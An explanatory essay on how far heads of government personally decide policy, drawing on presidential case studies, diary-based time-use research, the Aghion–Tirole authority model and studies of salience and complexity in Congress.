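# When heads of government decide policy themselves: issue salience, technical complexity and frontier AI

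## What does it mean for a head of government to decide a policy personally?

A head of government leads a country's executive. In the United States this is the president, and in most parliamentary systems it is the prime minister. For AI policy, the term also covers the leader of China's Communist Party. Departments, ministers and staff settle most of what the executive does, although people commonly credit the leader with nearly all of it. The leader may see a given policy late, for a few minutes, or not at all. Whether the leader's own choice shaped a policy, or the leader only put their name to it, is therefore a factual question to be answered case by case.

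*The Presidency at Mid Century*, an essay from the Eisenhower years, stated that "President and Presidency are synonymous no longer." By then the president's office had some 1,200 officials and standing arrangements for preparing decisions on the president's behalf in almost every phase of policy.

### The vocabulary

Issue salience is how much attention an issue gets and how much people care about it. Public salience is the attention and concern of voters and the media. The Weidenbaum Center's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports that the economy and inflation were the most common answers when more than 10,000 Americans were asked, from 2023 on, to name the country's most important problem. Salience to the leader is the leader's own concern, which can differ sharply from the public's. Eisenhower complained in private that a moon shot would be "useless",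 as the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige recounts in *Managing the President's Program* (2002), but the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had made a new space effort a political necessity.

Public salience is harder to measure than the polls suggest. Researchers usually rely on that same question about the most important problem, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answers mix two quantities. Take a voter *i* and an issue *j*. Let *b*ᵢⱼ be the weight the voter gives the issue when judging politicians, with all the voter's weights adding up to one. Let *S*ᵢⱼ be the policy the voter wants and *Q*ⱼ the policy in force. The weight is the issue's importance, and the distance |*S*ᵢⱼ − *Q*ⱼ| is the size of the problem. The voter names whichever issue has the largest product of the two:

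*b*ᵢⱼ × |*S*ᵢⱼ − *Q*ⱼ|ˣ, where *x* is usually 1 or 2.

Suppose a voter gives defence a weight of 0.6, and defence policy is one point away from what she wants. With *x* at 1, defence scores 0.6. If she gives roads a weight of 0.2 but roads policy is four points away from what she wants, roads score 0.8, and she tells the pollster "roads" although she cares three times as much about defence. In American data for 1973 to 2000, mentions of the economy rose when the economy weakened, which fits the argument. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two questions drew strikingly similar answers and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". When an issue jumps in the polls, the reason may therefore be that something has gone wrong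 rather than that people care more about the issue. This is a problem for any study that ties leaders' attention to salience.

Technical complexity is how much specialist knowledge a person needs to judge the options. Congress faced a technically complex question in 1954, when it had to decide how many years of low earnings a worker should be able to drop from the average that sets a Social Security pension.

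Delegation means leaving a decision to someone else, such as a minister, an adviser or an agency. Discretion is the range of choices open to whoever receives the decision. In a January 1954 message to Congress, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower*, Eisenhower asked for higher pensions under a new formula and delegated the formula to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. The Secretary's discretion was limited, because the formula had to raise both the minimum and the maximum pension and cover future retirees as well as current ones.

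Centralization means moving policy work from agencies to the leader's own office. After Sputnik, Eisenhower assigned the drafting of the bill that created NASA to his science adviser, James Killian, rather than to the Defense Department. The Pentagon had so little chance to comment that Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, joked that "Ike must have carried it through the Pentagon on a motorcycle". Centralization does not by itself show that the leader made any of the decisions.

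### A scale of involvement

A head of government decides a policy personally if its content would have been different had they chosen otherwise. Because leaders can be involved to different degrees, a scale is more useful than a yes-or-no classification.

| Step | What the leader does | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No involvement | Nothing; others decide, and the leader may never hear of it | A complete agency record with no trace of the leader |
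| 1. Formal approval | Assents to a finished text | A signature; a Cabinet minute recording assent |
| 2. Setting a direction | States an aim or criteria and leaves others to fill them in | A speech or instruction that predates the drafting |
| 3. Choosing among advisers' options | Picks one of several worked-out alternatives | An options memo with the leader's mark; matching accounts of a decision meeting |
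| 4. Starting or overriding | Brings the idea, or goes against the advice | Proof that the proposal began with the leader, or that advisers recommended something else |

At steps 3 and 4 the leader personally decides the policy in the full sense, while at step 2 the leader personally decides only the aim. Parts of the same policy can be at different steps, because a leader may insist on a goal, choose between two versions of the main provision and never read the rest.

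The scale will tend to understate a leader's indirect influence, which leaves little trace. Staff who know a leader well write what they expect the leader to accept, so a text that passes easily at step 1 may already reflect the leader's preferences. Keith Hennessey, who directed George W. Bush's National Economic Council, notes in *Why don't presidents delegate more policy power to their cabinet?* that White House staff are near the president every day and have a better sense than Cabinet secretaries of what the president wants.

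### Signatures, diaries and the leader's own word

A signature is close to the weakest evidence that a head of government decided something personally, though it looks like the best. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* that a president may direct a subordinate to affix his signature to a bill, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting, but may not delegate the decision to sign. The signed bill doesn't show who made that decision. In the 1800s the secretary of state or a minor official often signed pardons in the president's name, as the law professor Frank Bowman pointed out in PolitiFact's *Are Biden pardons void because he used an autopen*, and the signatures on some of Lincoln's pardons match neither one another nor Lincoln's own handwriting.

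Leaders sometimes overstate and sometimes understate their own role in decisions. Joe Biden said of his more than 4,000 clemency decisions, "I made every single one of those." In the same interview, excerpted in the Washington Examiner's *Biden insists he made every clemency decision* (2025), he explained that he had set the categories and that aides read him only prominent names, such as General Mark Milley's. By his own account, then, he was at step 3 or above for Milley but at step 2 for most of the people whose sentences he commuted, so he overstated his role when he said "every."

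Donald Trump, by contrast, played down his own role in March 2025, when reporters asked about the proclamation that invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, against a Venezuelan gang. "I didn't sign it," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says 'I didn't sign' Alien Enemies Act invocation* (2025). "Other people handled it." The proclamation bore his signature, and the White House then said that he had signed it personally and had been talking about the original act, which John Adams signed. That explanation doesn't fit well with the rest of his answer, in which he said that Marco Rubio, his secretary of state, "wanted them out, and we go along with that". If his answer is accurate, it describes step 1.

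Aides can use the leader's name for their own choices. Hennessey writes that department officials take orders from White House staff that they would refuse from one another, because they perceive the staff as speaking for the president. Officials who receive such an order may not be able to tell whether the president or the aide made the decision. In the House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025), the committee's Republican majority made an extreme version of this charge, alleging that aides exercised presidential authority without Biden's direct authorization. The Associated Press, in *Read the report* (2025), found no concrete evidence in the committee's report that aides had conspired to enact policies without Biden's knowledge. The committee also alleged poor documentation, but that would not prove that aides made the decisions.

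Diaries and meeting notes are better evidence, within limits. An appointments diary shows who met and for how long. Notes can show which choices were under discussion. When John F. Kennedy and his advisers hardened his civil rights proposals in the spring of 1963, his counsel Ted Sorensen listed the open choices, including whether to send Congress one bill or several. Such a list shows that live options reached the president's level, which points towards step 3, but it doesn't show who chose between them.

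### Two bills, forty years apart

Where in government officials wrote a proposal is a poor guide to how much the president decided. The two cases that open Rudalevige's study illustrate this, although they seem at first to show presidents taking policy away from their departments.

In January 1954 Eisenhower asked Congress to raise Social Security benefits and extend the programme to about ten million more people, including self-employed farmers, dentists and clergymen. Staff in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had written the plan. Nelson Rockefeller, the department's second-in-command, suggested in October 1953 that the president endorse an expansion in his next State of the Union address. Secretary Oveta Culp Hobby presented the plan to the Cabinet on November 20, her colleagues liked it, and Eisenhower approved it. He signed most of it into law in September 1954. On this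 account, the case belongs at step 1.

Eisenhower had already told Congress on February 2, 1953, two weeks into his presidency, that Social Security should promptly cover millions of people whom it left out. Hobby set up a group of twelve consultants "acting on this proposal", according to an actuaries' account of the time, *The 1952 Amendments to the Social Security Act*. In August Eisenhower sent Congress the resulting coverage plan, remarking that it would carry out the objectives he had expressed in February. He had a real choice of direction, because a rival proposal from the Chamber of Commerce was in circulation. Some critics suspected that proposal of aiming to replace the system with means-tested relief, whereas Eisenhower committed himself to keeping pensions tied to contributions and earnings. Coverage therefore belongs on step 2, although the line in his February speech may itself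 have come from someone else's draft. The pension formula, which he left to Hobby, belongs on step 1 at most.

Bill Clinton's health plan of 1993 looks like the opposite. People working in the White House wrote the plan, which aimed to guarantee every American insurance through regional purchasing bodies that would offer residents a choice of competing private plans. Five days after his inauguration, Clinton named his wife, Hillary Rodham Clinton, to chair a task force, and his aide Ira Magaziner ran the work under it. More than 500 people joined the working groups. Many came from the departments but did not represent them, and Magaziner kept even the technical analysis in the White House to control "what the Cabinet knew". The press and the public concluded that the president had handed health policy to his wife.

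Paul Starr, who worked on the plan as a White House adviser, disputes this in The American Prospect (2007). By his account, Clinton had settled on the basic model in September 1992, four months before the task force existed. Under that model, private insurers would compete for customers under a cap on total spending. The task force proved useless for reaching decisions and dissolved at the end of May without a recommendation. The important meetings took place outside it, usually in the Roosevelt Room, and Clinton ran them. He rejected his economic advisers' case for a minimal package of benefits, chose broad coverage and added prescription drugs for the elderly. His decision on benefits therefore fits step 3. His choice of the overall model falls between steps 3 and 4, because he made it before he had a White House staff but did not invent the model. Hundreds of smaller questions remained,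 too many for any president to settle personally.

Starr is not a neutral witness, because he had helped to develop the model and wrote while Hillary Clinton was running for president and the plan's failure was hurting her. Insiders' memoirs generally have this weakness, since the people who saw the most also have the most to defend. But he says where the meetings took place and what the president chose there, and Bill Clinton later told two journalists, against his own interest, that the failure was "entirely my mistake, no one else's". Starr also gives a reason to distrust the public version. He writes that presidents often play down their own part in a decision so that they can keep some distance from a policy that may fail.

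The press received many leaks, but they were misleading. Some members of the working groups passed on memos about proposals that nobody senior was considering, and Starr suspects they leaked them for that reason. In May 1993 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that health costs might rise by $100 billion a year. Magaziner had given a few senior officials three charts, showing gross costs, savings and net costs. The leaker supplied only the first, with the words that identified the figures as gross blanked out. Leaked documents seldom show what the leader thought of them.

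Proof that the White House decided a policy is therefore not proof that the president did. If Clinton had left the plan to his wife and Magaziner, the organization chart would have looked the same. Rudalevige classified a sample of nearly 400 presidential messages to Congress by their "preponderant source", meaning the part of the executive mainly responsible for the final form and content. His statistical results concern that source, not the president's personal role in the choice. He also contrasts the first pair of cases with a second. The NASA bill of 1958 came out of Eisenhower's White House, and a Clinton bill of 1995 on fraud in retirement accounts came out of the Labor Department, so the contrast between 1954 and 1993 is not just a difference between periods.

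A different explanation, based on a common view of how executives work, is that leaders personally shape salient issues, while technical ones default to agencies. If so, highly salient issues should fall at steps 2 to 4 of the scale and highly technical ones at steps 0 and 1. The retirement-account bill seems to fit. Health reform is harder to place because it was both salient and technical. In 1991 a Senate candidate in Pennsylvania came from 40 points behind to win on universal coverage, and working out the details of such a plan took hundreds of specialists. The explanation makes opposite predictions for an issue like that, so it is useful only if the evidence shows which prediction is usually correct.

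## Why do leaders leave most decisions to others?

Heads of government have the right to decide far more than they have time to understand. Herbert Simon described the general problem in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Readers therefore supply most of the time and effort a report takes. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever world events were lively. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials who read the dispatches, up to the foreign minister, could keep up.

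Simon judged any new unit in an organization by whether it takes in more information than it passes on. A department that condenses a year of work into a two-page memo saves the leader's attention, while one that refers every internal dispute to the leader uses it up. But whoever writes the memo largely determines what the leader will know.

Jones and Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that agencies, interest groups, think tanks and academics give policymakers more information than they can use, and that choosing which problem to look at is harder than getting information. Because agenda space is limited, the same bad news may lead to action in a quiet month but be overlooked in a busy one.

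Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, borrow Simon's distinction between parallel processing, in which an organization's parts handle different issues at the same time, and serial processing, in which the organization takes up one or a few issues at a time. Communities of specialists in agencies, congressional committees and interest groups deal with thousands of issues in parallel, mostly out of public view, while Congress and the president take up high-profile issues serially. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, describes the move from many issues to one, known as the "serial shift", as a requirement for making any decision.

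Crime policy moved beyond the specialists in the late 1960s. Federal involvement had been modest until then. Press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who named crime as the most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Coverage, hearings and public concern then stopped rising and falling together, and the issue went back to the specialists. This evidence doesn't show how much of the policy Lyndon Johnson chose himself.

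### What presidents do with their time

The Presidential Daily Diary is the official record of a president's travel, meetings and telephone calls, according to the National Archives' *Presidential Records*. Sullivan's *The President's Work in 100 Days* (2020) used these diaries to study the opening months of presidencies from Eisenhower to George W. Bush. From Johnson onwards, the president's working day averaged 14½ hours, seven days a week, compared with about ten hours for Eisenhower and Kennedy. Sullivan's categories add up to roughly forty separate activities a day, or about one every twenty minutes.

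The 14½ hours include family time and travel, which take up nearly a fifth of the day. Narrower definitions of work give much smaller totals. Bill Clinton, frustrated that he could not find time to think, ordered a study of his schedule. The Conversation's *A brief history of presidential lethargy* reports that a second study, two years later, put his working week at 50 hours, with 36 percent spent on public events and 29 percent on scheduled meetings. That left about seventeen hours a week for thinking, telephone calls and office work.

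Presidents since Johnson spent only 2.8 percent of their day, or about 25 minutes, on economic and budget management, even though the public cares a great deal about the economy. Sullivan suggested, according to Live Science's *What does the president do all day?*, that the share is small because presidents often delegate the economy to experts. If so, complexity outweighs salience here. The category is narrow, though, because Sullivan counts legislative leadership separately, and a president who bargains with Congress over a tax bill is also making economic policy.

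Ronald Reagan's first Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, complained that he and Reagan had never discussed economic policy one-to-one and that he learned Reagan's views from the newspapers. The diary confirms that they had no one-to-one meetings in the first hundred days. But it also lists 58 meetings that both men attended, often with fewer than five people present, and Sullivan thinks the budget very likely came up at least once.

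Presidents have little contact with agency officials. Only 9 percent of their contacts were with executive branch officials outside the White House, a share that Sullivan calculates had fallen by 55 percent since Eisenhower and Kennedy. White House staff accounted for 26 percent, and presidents spent another quarter working alone, increasingly on written memos. When national output falls or hostilities break out, presidents spend somewhat less time alone and somewhat more with agency experts.

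Scholars disagree about how much a president's use of time depends on the individual. Sullivan found that presidents divided their time too similarly to be told apart in the data. Beckmann and Kaminski (2023), in *Speaking, Thinking, and Being President*, compared Jimmy Carter's diaries with those of Reagan's first term and concluded that the use of time depends on who holds the office, because presidents differ in stamina, priorities and efficiency. A study of sampled days from 1961 to 2008, summarized in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Inside the Oval Office*, also found large differences in the length of the day and the mix of activities. Sullivan's own figures show differences in the length of the day, with Carter and Clinton averaging over 17 hours and George W. Bush about 12. The studies that go beyond the first hundred days are probably the better guide, since new presidents all face much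 the same tasks.

Richard Nixon is the extreme case. *Did Nixon quit before he resigned?* (2017), also by Matthew Beckmann, counted his conversations of five minutes or more with eleven top officials. Nixon had about 65 a week in his first term, 40 a week in 1973 and fewer than ten a week in 1974. The number fell suddenly in December 1973, when Gerald Ford became vice president, eight months before Nixon resigned. During those months, others must have settled much of what Nixon would once have discussed with them. He kept holding public events at much the same rate, so his public schedule did not show the change.

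Roll Call's *Presidential Office Hours FDR to Trump* (2018) notes that presidential diaries usually stay closed for a couple of decades. This seriously limits research on recent leaders, because a public schedule is only a plan released to the public, while a diary records what happened.

### Formal and real authority

Lack of time explains why leaders leave many decisions to others, but not which ones. A model by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, helps explain which. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A president has formal authority over the executive branch but, they note, has real authority over only a small number of its decisions.

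In the model, a leader and an agency face several possible policies that look alike at first. Both can put effort into learning what the policies would do. The leader succeeds with probability *E* and the agency with probability *e*; whoever fails learns nothing. A leader who succeeds picks their own favourite, whatever the agency recommends. If only the agency succeeds, it proposes its favourite and the leader accepts, because a guess could turn out much worse. If neither succeeds, no policy is adopted. On the involvement scale, a leader who accepts the agency's proposal is at step 1, and one who chooses the policy is at step 3, or step 4 if the choice goes against the agency's advice.

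The leader's favourite policy is worth *B* to the leader, and the agency's favourite is worth *αB* to the leader on average, where *α* is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the agency's favourite suits the leader. The agency's favourite is worth *b* to the agency.

Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of learning in a general form. A convenient special case is quadratic cost, ½*kE*² for the leader and ½*ce*² for the agency, so that each further gain in certainty costs more than the last. The leader's expected payoff is then

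*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − ½*kE*².

A slightly higher *E* gives the leader a better chance of getting *B* instead of the *eαB* they could expect from relying on the agency. The extra effort costs *kE* at the margin, and the leader stops where gain and cost are equal. The agency makes a similar calculation, knowing that its work counts only if the leader has not learned the options. The results are

*E* = (*B*/*k*)(1 − *αe*)

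*e* = (*b*/*c*)(1 − *E*).

Here *B* is the issue's salience to the leader, *k* is the leader's cost of learning, which rises with technical complexity, and *c* is the agency's cost, which falls as agency capacity grows. The leader looks less closely when the agency is well informed and its choices suit the leader. The agency works less when it expects the leader to overrule it. Charles Cameron and John de Figueiredo later built this effect into a theory of presidents and demotivated officials.

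### A worked example

Let *b*/*c* be 0.8 and *α* be 0.75, both invented for illustration. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *E* = 0.4(*B*/*k*) / (1 − 0.6(*B*/*k*)), which produces the following rounded figures.

| *B*/*k* | Leader learns the options (*E*) | Agency learns the options (*e*) | Agency's proposal goes through | Someone informed decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
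| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

A leader with little at stake relative to the effort of learning about an issue almost never knows enough to choose, and the agency has real authority. When the ratio of stake to effort, *B*/*k*, is 0.9, the leader usually chooses and the agency prepares little.

Partial involvement by the leader can be the worst arrangement. At a *B*/*k* of 0.5, the leader looks into the matter often enough to discourage the agency but not often enough to replace its work, and the chance that the decision is made by someone informed drops to 0.69. Before counting effort, the leader's expected benefit is about 0.59 of *B*, the same as at a *B*/*k* of 0.1, even though the leader is nearly seven times as likely to have learned the options. The dip in informed decisions appears in these equations only if *b*/*c* is above one half, because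 a weakly motivated or poorly equipped agency makes little effort to begin with.

A leader who trusts the agency less looks into the decision harder, but usually still learns too little to overrule it. If *α* falls from 0.75 to 0.25 while *B*/*k* stays at 0.1, *E* roughly doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08. The leader now expects the agency to choose poorly, but about 92% of the time doesn't know enough to replace its choice.

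A leader also has more than one agency. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a superior with *m* identical subordinates, where the superior's cost of effort depends on the total effort spent on all of them. With quadratic costs, this amounts to dividing *B*/*k* by *m*. A leader who would learn the options with probability 0.78 with one agency would learn them with probability 0.04 for each agency with nine. Aghion and Tirole also mention, but set aside, a possible outcome in which the superior gives all their attention to a few subordinates and none to the rest. That looks much more like the serial handling of issues that Jones and Baumgartner describe.

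In the model, overload is even useful, because it makes a leader's promise not to interfere believable. A leader who promised to play golf instead would not be believed, because they could always come back to the office.

Leaders can go further and give away the right to decide, so that they can no longer overrule the agency. In the example with *B*/*k* at 0.5, this raises the leader's expected payoff, net of effort, from 0.51 to 0.56 of *B*, assuming that the leader's choices suit the agency as well as the agency's suit the leader. If the figure for how well each side's choices suit the other is 0.25, giving up the decision lowers the payoff from 0.31 to 0.21 of *B*. Aghion and Tirole conclude that leaders are more likely to hand over decisions that matter little to them, that matter a lot to the agency, that they can trust the agency to make, or that are so new that the leader has no expertise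 of their own.

### Issues that are both salient and complex

Salience raises the stake, *B*, and complexity raises the learning cost, *k*. These have opposite effects on *E* and enter its equation only as a ratio, so an issue with a stake of 1 and a learning cost of 2 gives the same result as one with a stake of 10 and a learning cost of 20. The model therefore fits the common view of how executives work when an issue is high on one quality and low on the other. When an issue is high on both, like health reform in 1993, the model doesn't predict whether the leader or the agency will decide. William Gormley's typology, which classifies issues by salience and complexity, puts such issues in a separate category.

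Complexity may also make learning harder for the agency. Suppose *B*/*k* is 0.5 and the agency has so little expertise that *b*/*c* is 0.4 instead of 0.8. The leader's *E* then rises from 0.29 to 0.41, because the agency produces less good work to rely on. A technical subject should therefore stay with an agency mainly when the agency can master it. Salience can also lower *E*, if officials prepare more thoroughly because they have more to gain from getting their own policy through on a prominent issue.

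For a similar reason, it is unclear whether urgency makes leaders delegate more. An emergency leaves them less time to learn about an issue but usually raises the stakes. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior with little time makes only a cursory check of a subordinate's proposal and is more likely to approve it. But according to Live Science, John F. Kennedy's attention to military duties more than doubled during the Bay of Pigs crisis of 1961.

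### What the model leaves out

The basic model has no separate role for White House staff. They make it easier for the leader to learn about an issue, but they also select what the leader learns, so a president who feels well informed may be choosing between the only two options an aide kept. Aghion and Tirole do discuss handing decisions to an intermediary whose aims lie between the leader's and the agency's, which describes some advisers well.

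The model also leaves out rivals. Departments, Congress and outside groups compete, and a losing side has a strong incentive to bring the leader information without being asked. This makes *k* smaller than the subject's difficulty alone would suggest. Aghion and Tirole consider subordinates who answer to several superiors, such as ministries or chambers of Congress, and find no general rule, because a subordinate may play the superiors off against each other or may be blocked by a veto.

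The model also leaves out blame, since a policy's value to the leader does not depend on who chose it. A politician who expects a policy to fail may prefer that an agency be seen choosing it, even when the politician knows the options perfectly well. The politician could also make the choice and hide having done so, as Paul Starr suspected presidents often do.

Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.

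For heads of government, the model's most important assumption is that an uninformed leader never acts alone. Aghion and Tirole justify it by supposing that at least one option is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. But some leaders don't think they are choosing blindly. They may have held a firm view since long before they took office, trust their instincts over a briefing, or commit themselves in a speech before anyone has worked out the options, as Eisenhower did on Social Security. The model leaves out leaders who set a direction first and leave the learning to others.

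## Do presidents act on salient issues and leave technical ones alone?

Gormley developed his typology in 1986 to explain why the politics of regulation differ so much between issues. He sorted issues by salience and complexity and named four common patterns, each with its own participants, decision criteria and "pathologies", or ways of going wrong.

Much of this follows from incentives. Elected politicians who ignore a salient issue may lose votes at the next election. Politicians rely on experts for complex issues, and hardly anyone follows obscure ones except the officials in charge and the people or firms they regulate.

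| Pattern | Salience | Complexity | Example | Who has reason to take part | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing room | High | Low | Civil rights | Elected politicians, citizens' groups, journalists | Politicians settle for gestures that please voters |
| Operating room | High | High | Clean air | Politicians, senior officials, scientists | Politicians promise what experts can't deliver, or experts make political choices that voters can't follow |
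| Board room | Low | High | Farm price supports | Agency specialists and the industry | The industry gets the rules it wants |
| Street level | Low | Low | Routine inspections | Junior officials and the people they deal with | Officials treat similar cases differently and nobody notices |

The civil rights, clean air and farm examples come from Eshbaugh-Soha and Peake (2004), in *Presidential Influence Over the Systemic Agenda*. They regard the labels as relative, because civil rights law has technical parts and public interest in clean air rises and falls.

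The typology suggests that heads of government decide hearing-room issues themselves and leave board-room issues to agencies, which is the common view of how executives work. Like Aghion and Tirole's model, it does not clearly predict who decides operating-room issues. Matthew Eshbaugh-Soha extended the typology to presidents and Congress in *The Conditioning Effects of Policy Salience and Complexity on American Political Institutions* (2006). Balla and Deering used it in *Salience, complexity and state resistance to federal mandates* (2015) to study why some American states resisted four federal laws, including the Affordable Care Act.

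### What Congress does with salient issues

Most early research on political control examined whether politicians succeed when they try to direct an agency. In *Salience, complexity, and the legislative direction of regulatory bureaucracies*, Ringquist, Worsham and Eisner (2003) examined when politicians try. They studied the use of legislation to direct four federal regulatory agencies between 1949 and 1996, and concluded that salience and complexity help predict its use.

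Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, studied 247 major laws from 1947 to 1992. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran had already calculated the share of each law's provisions that let the executive make policy, for example by issuing waivers or by awarding grants on criteria that an agency sets. Lavertu compared that share with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, sorted into 19 policy areas. Eight areas, including transport, farming and banking, got no mentions in the median year. Laws in those areas gave the executive policymaking authority in 36 percent of their provisions on average, compared with 25 percent in the other eleven.

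The size of that gap depends on a few subjects. Americans named the economy far more often than anything else, and laws on it delegated only 7 percent of their provisions. Without those 27 laws, the high-attention figure rises from 25 percent to about 29. Laws on health and the environment delegated 43 and 47 percent, but both subjects barely qualify as high-attention, and moving them to the low-attention group would widen the gap to 18 points. Congress may have delegated so much on these two subjects because the rules require specialists. But economic policy is technical too, and Lavertu had no measure of complexity to test this explanation.

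An issue's usual level of attention predicted delegation better than its level when the law passed. Using the long-run figure also reduces the problem Wlezien identified in Gallup's question, because a few bad years barely change a median taken over more than half a century.

Lavertu's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that organized interests want the details fixed in the law if they expect the public to stay interested, because a later administration can't easily change them there. If they expect public interest to fade, they prefer a vague law so they can argue the details quietly with the agency afterwards. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis, fits this account. The public was briefly outraged about banking, but one industry lobbyist estimated that the law settled no more than a quarter of the details. The Consumer Bankers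 Association stopped lobbying Congress well before the bill passed to prepare for the rule-writing.

None of this supports the idea that presidents take over salient issues. When a law gives the executive branch little discretion, the president has little too. Lavertu also links high-salience areas to agencies designed to be insulated from political control. Presidents may therefore have fewer executive decisions to make on the domestic issues voters care about most, and may have to exert more of their influence through Congress.

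### Why popularity helps on technical bills

At the end of the Gulf War in 1991, 89 percent of Americans approved of George H. W. Bush, the highest figure Gallup had recorded. But a majority of the House voted against his crime bill, which his aides called a keystone of his agenda. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi (2002) argue in *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success* that he chose the wrong kind of issue.

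Popularity could help a president in Congress in two ways. Members who want to be re-elected may treat high approval as a sign that voters like the president's policies. A popular president may also change voters' minds, and earlier research put the effect of repeated speeches at five to ten percentage points. Both work only if voters have noticed the issue but have no firm opinion on it. Voters already had firm opinions on crime, so members of Congress learned nothing new about their constituents from Bush's popularity.

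Canes-Wrone and de Marchi tested this on 208 House votes between 1989 and 2000 on which the president had taken a position. They measured salience by counting the articles in 36 newspapers that discussed each bill in the headline or opening paragraphs in the months around the vote. Twenty-seven votes had no coverage, while the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the 1994 crime bill had more than 1,000 articles each. They classed bills on business, finance, energy, trade and the environment as complex, and bills on subjects such as abortion, guns, crime and civil rights as simple. Polls supported this division. On average, 51 percent of respondents said they knew little or nothing about the complex subjects, compared with 19 percent for the simple ones, and opinion on the complex subjects varied far more from year to year.

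Their basic model is

Pr(the House sides with the president) = Φ(*β*₀ + *β*₁ × approval + controls),

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The controls include the share of House seats held by the president's party and whether the vote was on overriding a veto. Across all 208 votes, *β*₁ was 0.47 with a standard error of 0.92, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across the 67 votes that were both complex and highly salient, it was 3.97 with a standard error of 1.60.

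Ten more points of approval add 0.1 × 3.97, or about 0.4, to the sum in the brackets. Near the middle of the curve, probability rises by roughly 0.4 per unit of that sum, so the president's chance of winning rises by about 16 percentage points.

A second model uses every vote and lets the effect of approval vary with both qualities. If *S* is the number of articles in hundreds, the estimates imply that the effect of approval is

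−0.46 + 4.40*S* on a complex issue and

0.80 − 1.89*S* on a simple one.

When a complex bill gets ten articles of coverage, the president's approval has no effect. With 100 articles, the effect is 3.9, almost the same as in the smaller sample. On a simple bill, more coverage doesn't help the president. These estimates are rough, because the only approval term statistically distinguishable from zero is the one that combines approval with both salience and complexity.

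If presidents put their effort where it gets results, a popular president should look for technical issues that the public is watching. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi draw this conclusion and point out that presidents have some choice over which bills to promote. An unpopular president would have much less reason to get involved in the same issue. The common view treats complexity only as a deterrent, so it doesn't account for this.

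The mix of votes also fits the common view poorly. Of the 103 votes with above-median coverage, 67 were on complex subjects, so salient issues were more often technical than not. (The paper gives the median as 24 articles in one place and 17 in another.) The largest group, 74 votes, was on complex bills with little coverage, the kind presidents supposedly leave to others. But the sample leaves out every vote on which the president took no position, so it can't show how often presidents get involved in such bills. Announcing a position also requires very little of a president, and an aide may have chosen it.

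Eshbaugh-Soha (2010), in *How Policy Conditions the Impact of Presidential Speeches on Legislative Success*, found the same pattern for speeches. Presidential rhetoric raised the chance of winning House votes on policies that were both salient and complex. He explains the pattern differently, arguing that speeches inform legislators about a bill without changing public opinion. The votes he studied come from the same chamber and the same twelve years as those in the earlier study, so the two results are only partly independent.

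Both tests cover just two presidents, Bush and Bill Clinton. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi left out foreign policy, where they thought presidents had more influence anyway, and taxes and spending, where a single bill often mixes simple and complex questions.

Their measure of complexity also differs from the one that matters for delegation. They measured how much voters know and how settled voters' opinions are, but a leader deciding whether to rely on an agency has to consider how much work it would take to judge the options. The two measures often agree, but a president who spent years as a governor negotiating over electricity prices may find energy policy easy even though most voters don't. Abortion is simple by their measure, yet a decision on how to regulate an abortion drug can depend on clinical evidence.

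### Presidents also make issues salient

If salience draws presidents in, it has to come first. Eshbaugh-Soha and Peake looked at the order of events, using monthly figures from 1950 to 1998 for civil rights and farming and from 1968 for clean air. They counted pages on each subject in the president's published papers, articles in an index of magazines, and days of congressional hearings. In simplified form, their equation for press coverage is

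*M*ₜ = *a* + *bM*ₜ₋₁ + *cP*ₜ₋₁ + *dC*ₜ₋₁ + *gA*ₜ + error,

where *M* is magazine coverage in month *t*, *P* is presidential statements, *C* is hearings and *A* is the president's approval rating. If *c* differs from zero, last month's presidential statements help to predict this month's coverage, beyond what earlier coverage and hearings already predict. A matching equation with *P* on the left tests the reverse. The table gives the probability of seeing so strong a link by chance if none existed, so small numbers are evidence of a link.

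| Policy | Presidential statements predict coverage | Coverage predicts presidential statements |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Clean air | 0.030 | 0.379 |
| Farm policy | 0.124 | 0.003 |

On civil rights, presidents both led the press and followed it. Lyndon Johnson and Gerald Ford tended to lead, Ronald Reagan tended to follow, and John F. Kennedy did both. On clean air, a salient and technical subject, presidents led. They spoke about air pollution when magazines covered it, but the timing suggests that they were drawing attention to the issue rather than responding to public concern.

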